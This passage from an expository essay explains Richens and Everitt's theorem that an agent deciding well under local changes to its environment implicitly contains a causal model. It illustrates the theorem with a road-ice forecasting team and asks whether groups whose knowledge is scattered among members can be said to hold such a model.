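The outsider first blocks the drain and announces some chance of salting the road, which would prevent ice. If the team knows how likely ice is on its road, it will keep forecasting ice until the announced chance of salting reaches one in six, because the chance of ice is then 0.6 × 5/6 = 0.5. Next, the outsider clears the drain and announces some chance of spraying the road with water, which would make ice certain. The team will start forecasting ice when the chance of spraying passes four in nine,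 because 0.1 × 5/9 + 4/9 = 0.5. From these two switching points, the outsider can calculate that the chance of ice is 60% with the drain blocked and 10% with it clear, and therefore how much the drain affects the ice.

Richens and Everitt generalize this method to all the variables that affect an agent's score. Apart from some finely balanced environments, their theorem holds under four main conditions:

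1. The agent makes the best decision after every local change to the environment, and after every random mixture of such changes. A local change resets or shifts one variable without depending on the others, as salting the road does.
2. The agent responds to each change without relearning, although the experimenter may tell it what has changed.
3. Some differences in the environment make a different decision best.
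4. The decision does not affect the parts of the environment that determine the score. A forecast of ice, for example, does not make the road any icier.

If the agent's decisions are close to the best but not optimal, its model may contain errors and leave out weak causal links. When the shortfall in score is small, the possible errors grow in proportion to it. Richens and Everitt also proved the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to find good decisions after such changes.

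The second condition requires more than adapting to changed consequences. The homeostat adapted by trying random settings until one worked, which required no model. A group that recovers after weeks of trial and error may have done much the same. To apply the theorem to the number game, the experimenter would have to announce that "too high" and "too low" had swapped meanings, without saying how to respond, and see whether the group's next choice was right.

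The fourth condition excludes most of the tests on groups, since opening a window changes the temperature and foraging changes the supply of food. Richens and Everitt expect their result to extend to such cases. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves a similar result for agents that pursue many different goals, and gives an algorithm that uses their policies to recover what they know about where each action leads. It also proves that an optimal agent that considers only immediate results does not need this knowledge, so a test of whether a group has a model should include goals that take several steps to reach. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) continues this work for decisions under uncertainty with selection theorems, which state what any sufficiently successful agent must be like.

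### Knowledge scattered among the members

Richens and Everitt's proof uses only the agent's decisions, so it does not matter where in the agent the knowledge is. Suppose one member of the forecasting team knows how often the road ices over when the drain is blocked, and another knows how often it ices over when the drain is clear. A coordinator checks the drain and asks the appropriate member. The outsider will recover both figures from the team's forecasts and can then calculate the drain's effect, although nobody on the team knows that the drain makes any difference. In this sense the group has a causal model that none of its members has.

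However, Richens and Everitt claim only that the agent's policy is "informationally equivalent" to a causal model, so anyone with access to the policy could work out anything they could learn from the model. This does not mean that the agent can use the information in the same way. Block's machine would also have a causal model in this sense if its table covered all the necessary changes, so the theorem does not answer his objection.

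A new task can show whether the group can use what its members know. Suppose the experimenter asks the forecasting team whether it is worth paying somebody to clear the drain. To answer, someone has to compare the two members' figures, 60% and 10%. If the members never exchange them, the team will do no better than guessing, despite its perfect forecasting record. A group with a procedure for combining such facts could answer correctly, as Han's groups did when they collected clues in a shared table.

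The theorem applies most directly to groups that pool their information in a single decision, such as a board of directors. In a crowd or an ant colony, the members act separately on different information. Even at their best, they may do much worse than a single agent with all their information could. The larger this shortfall, the less the theorem implies about what the group knows. Richens and Everitt also take the agent's goal as given, so forecasters who each wanted the point for themselves could satisfy the theorem just as well as a team with a goal of its own.
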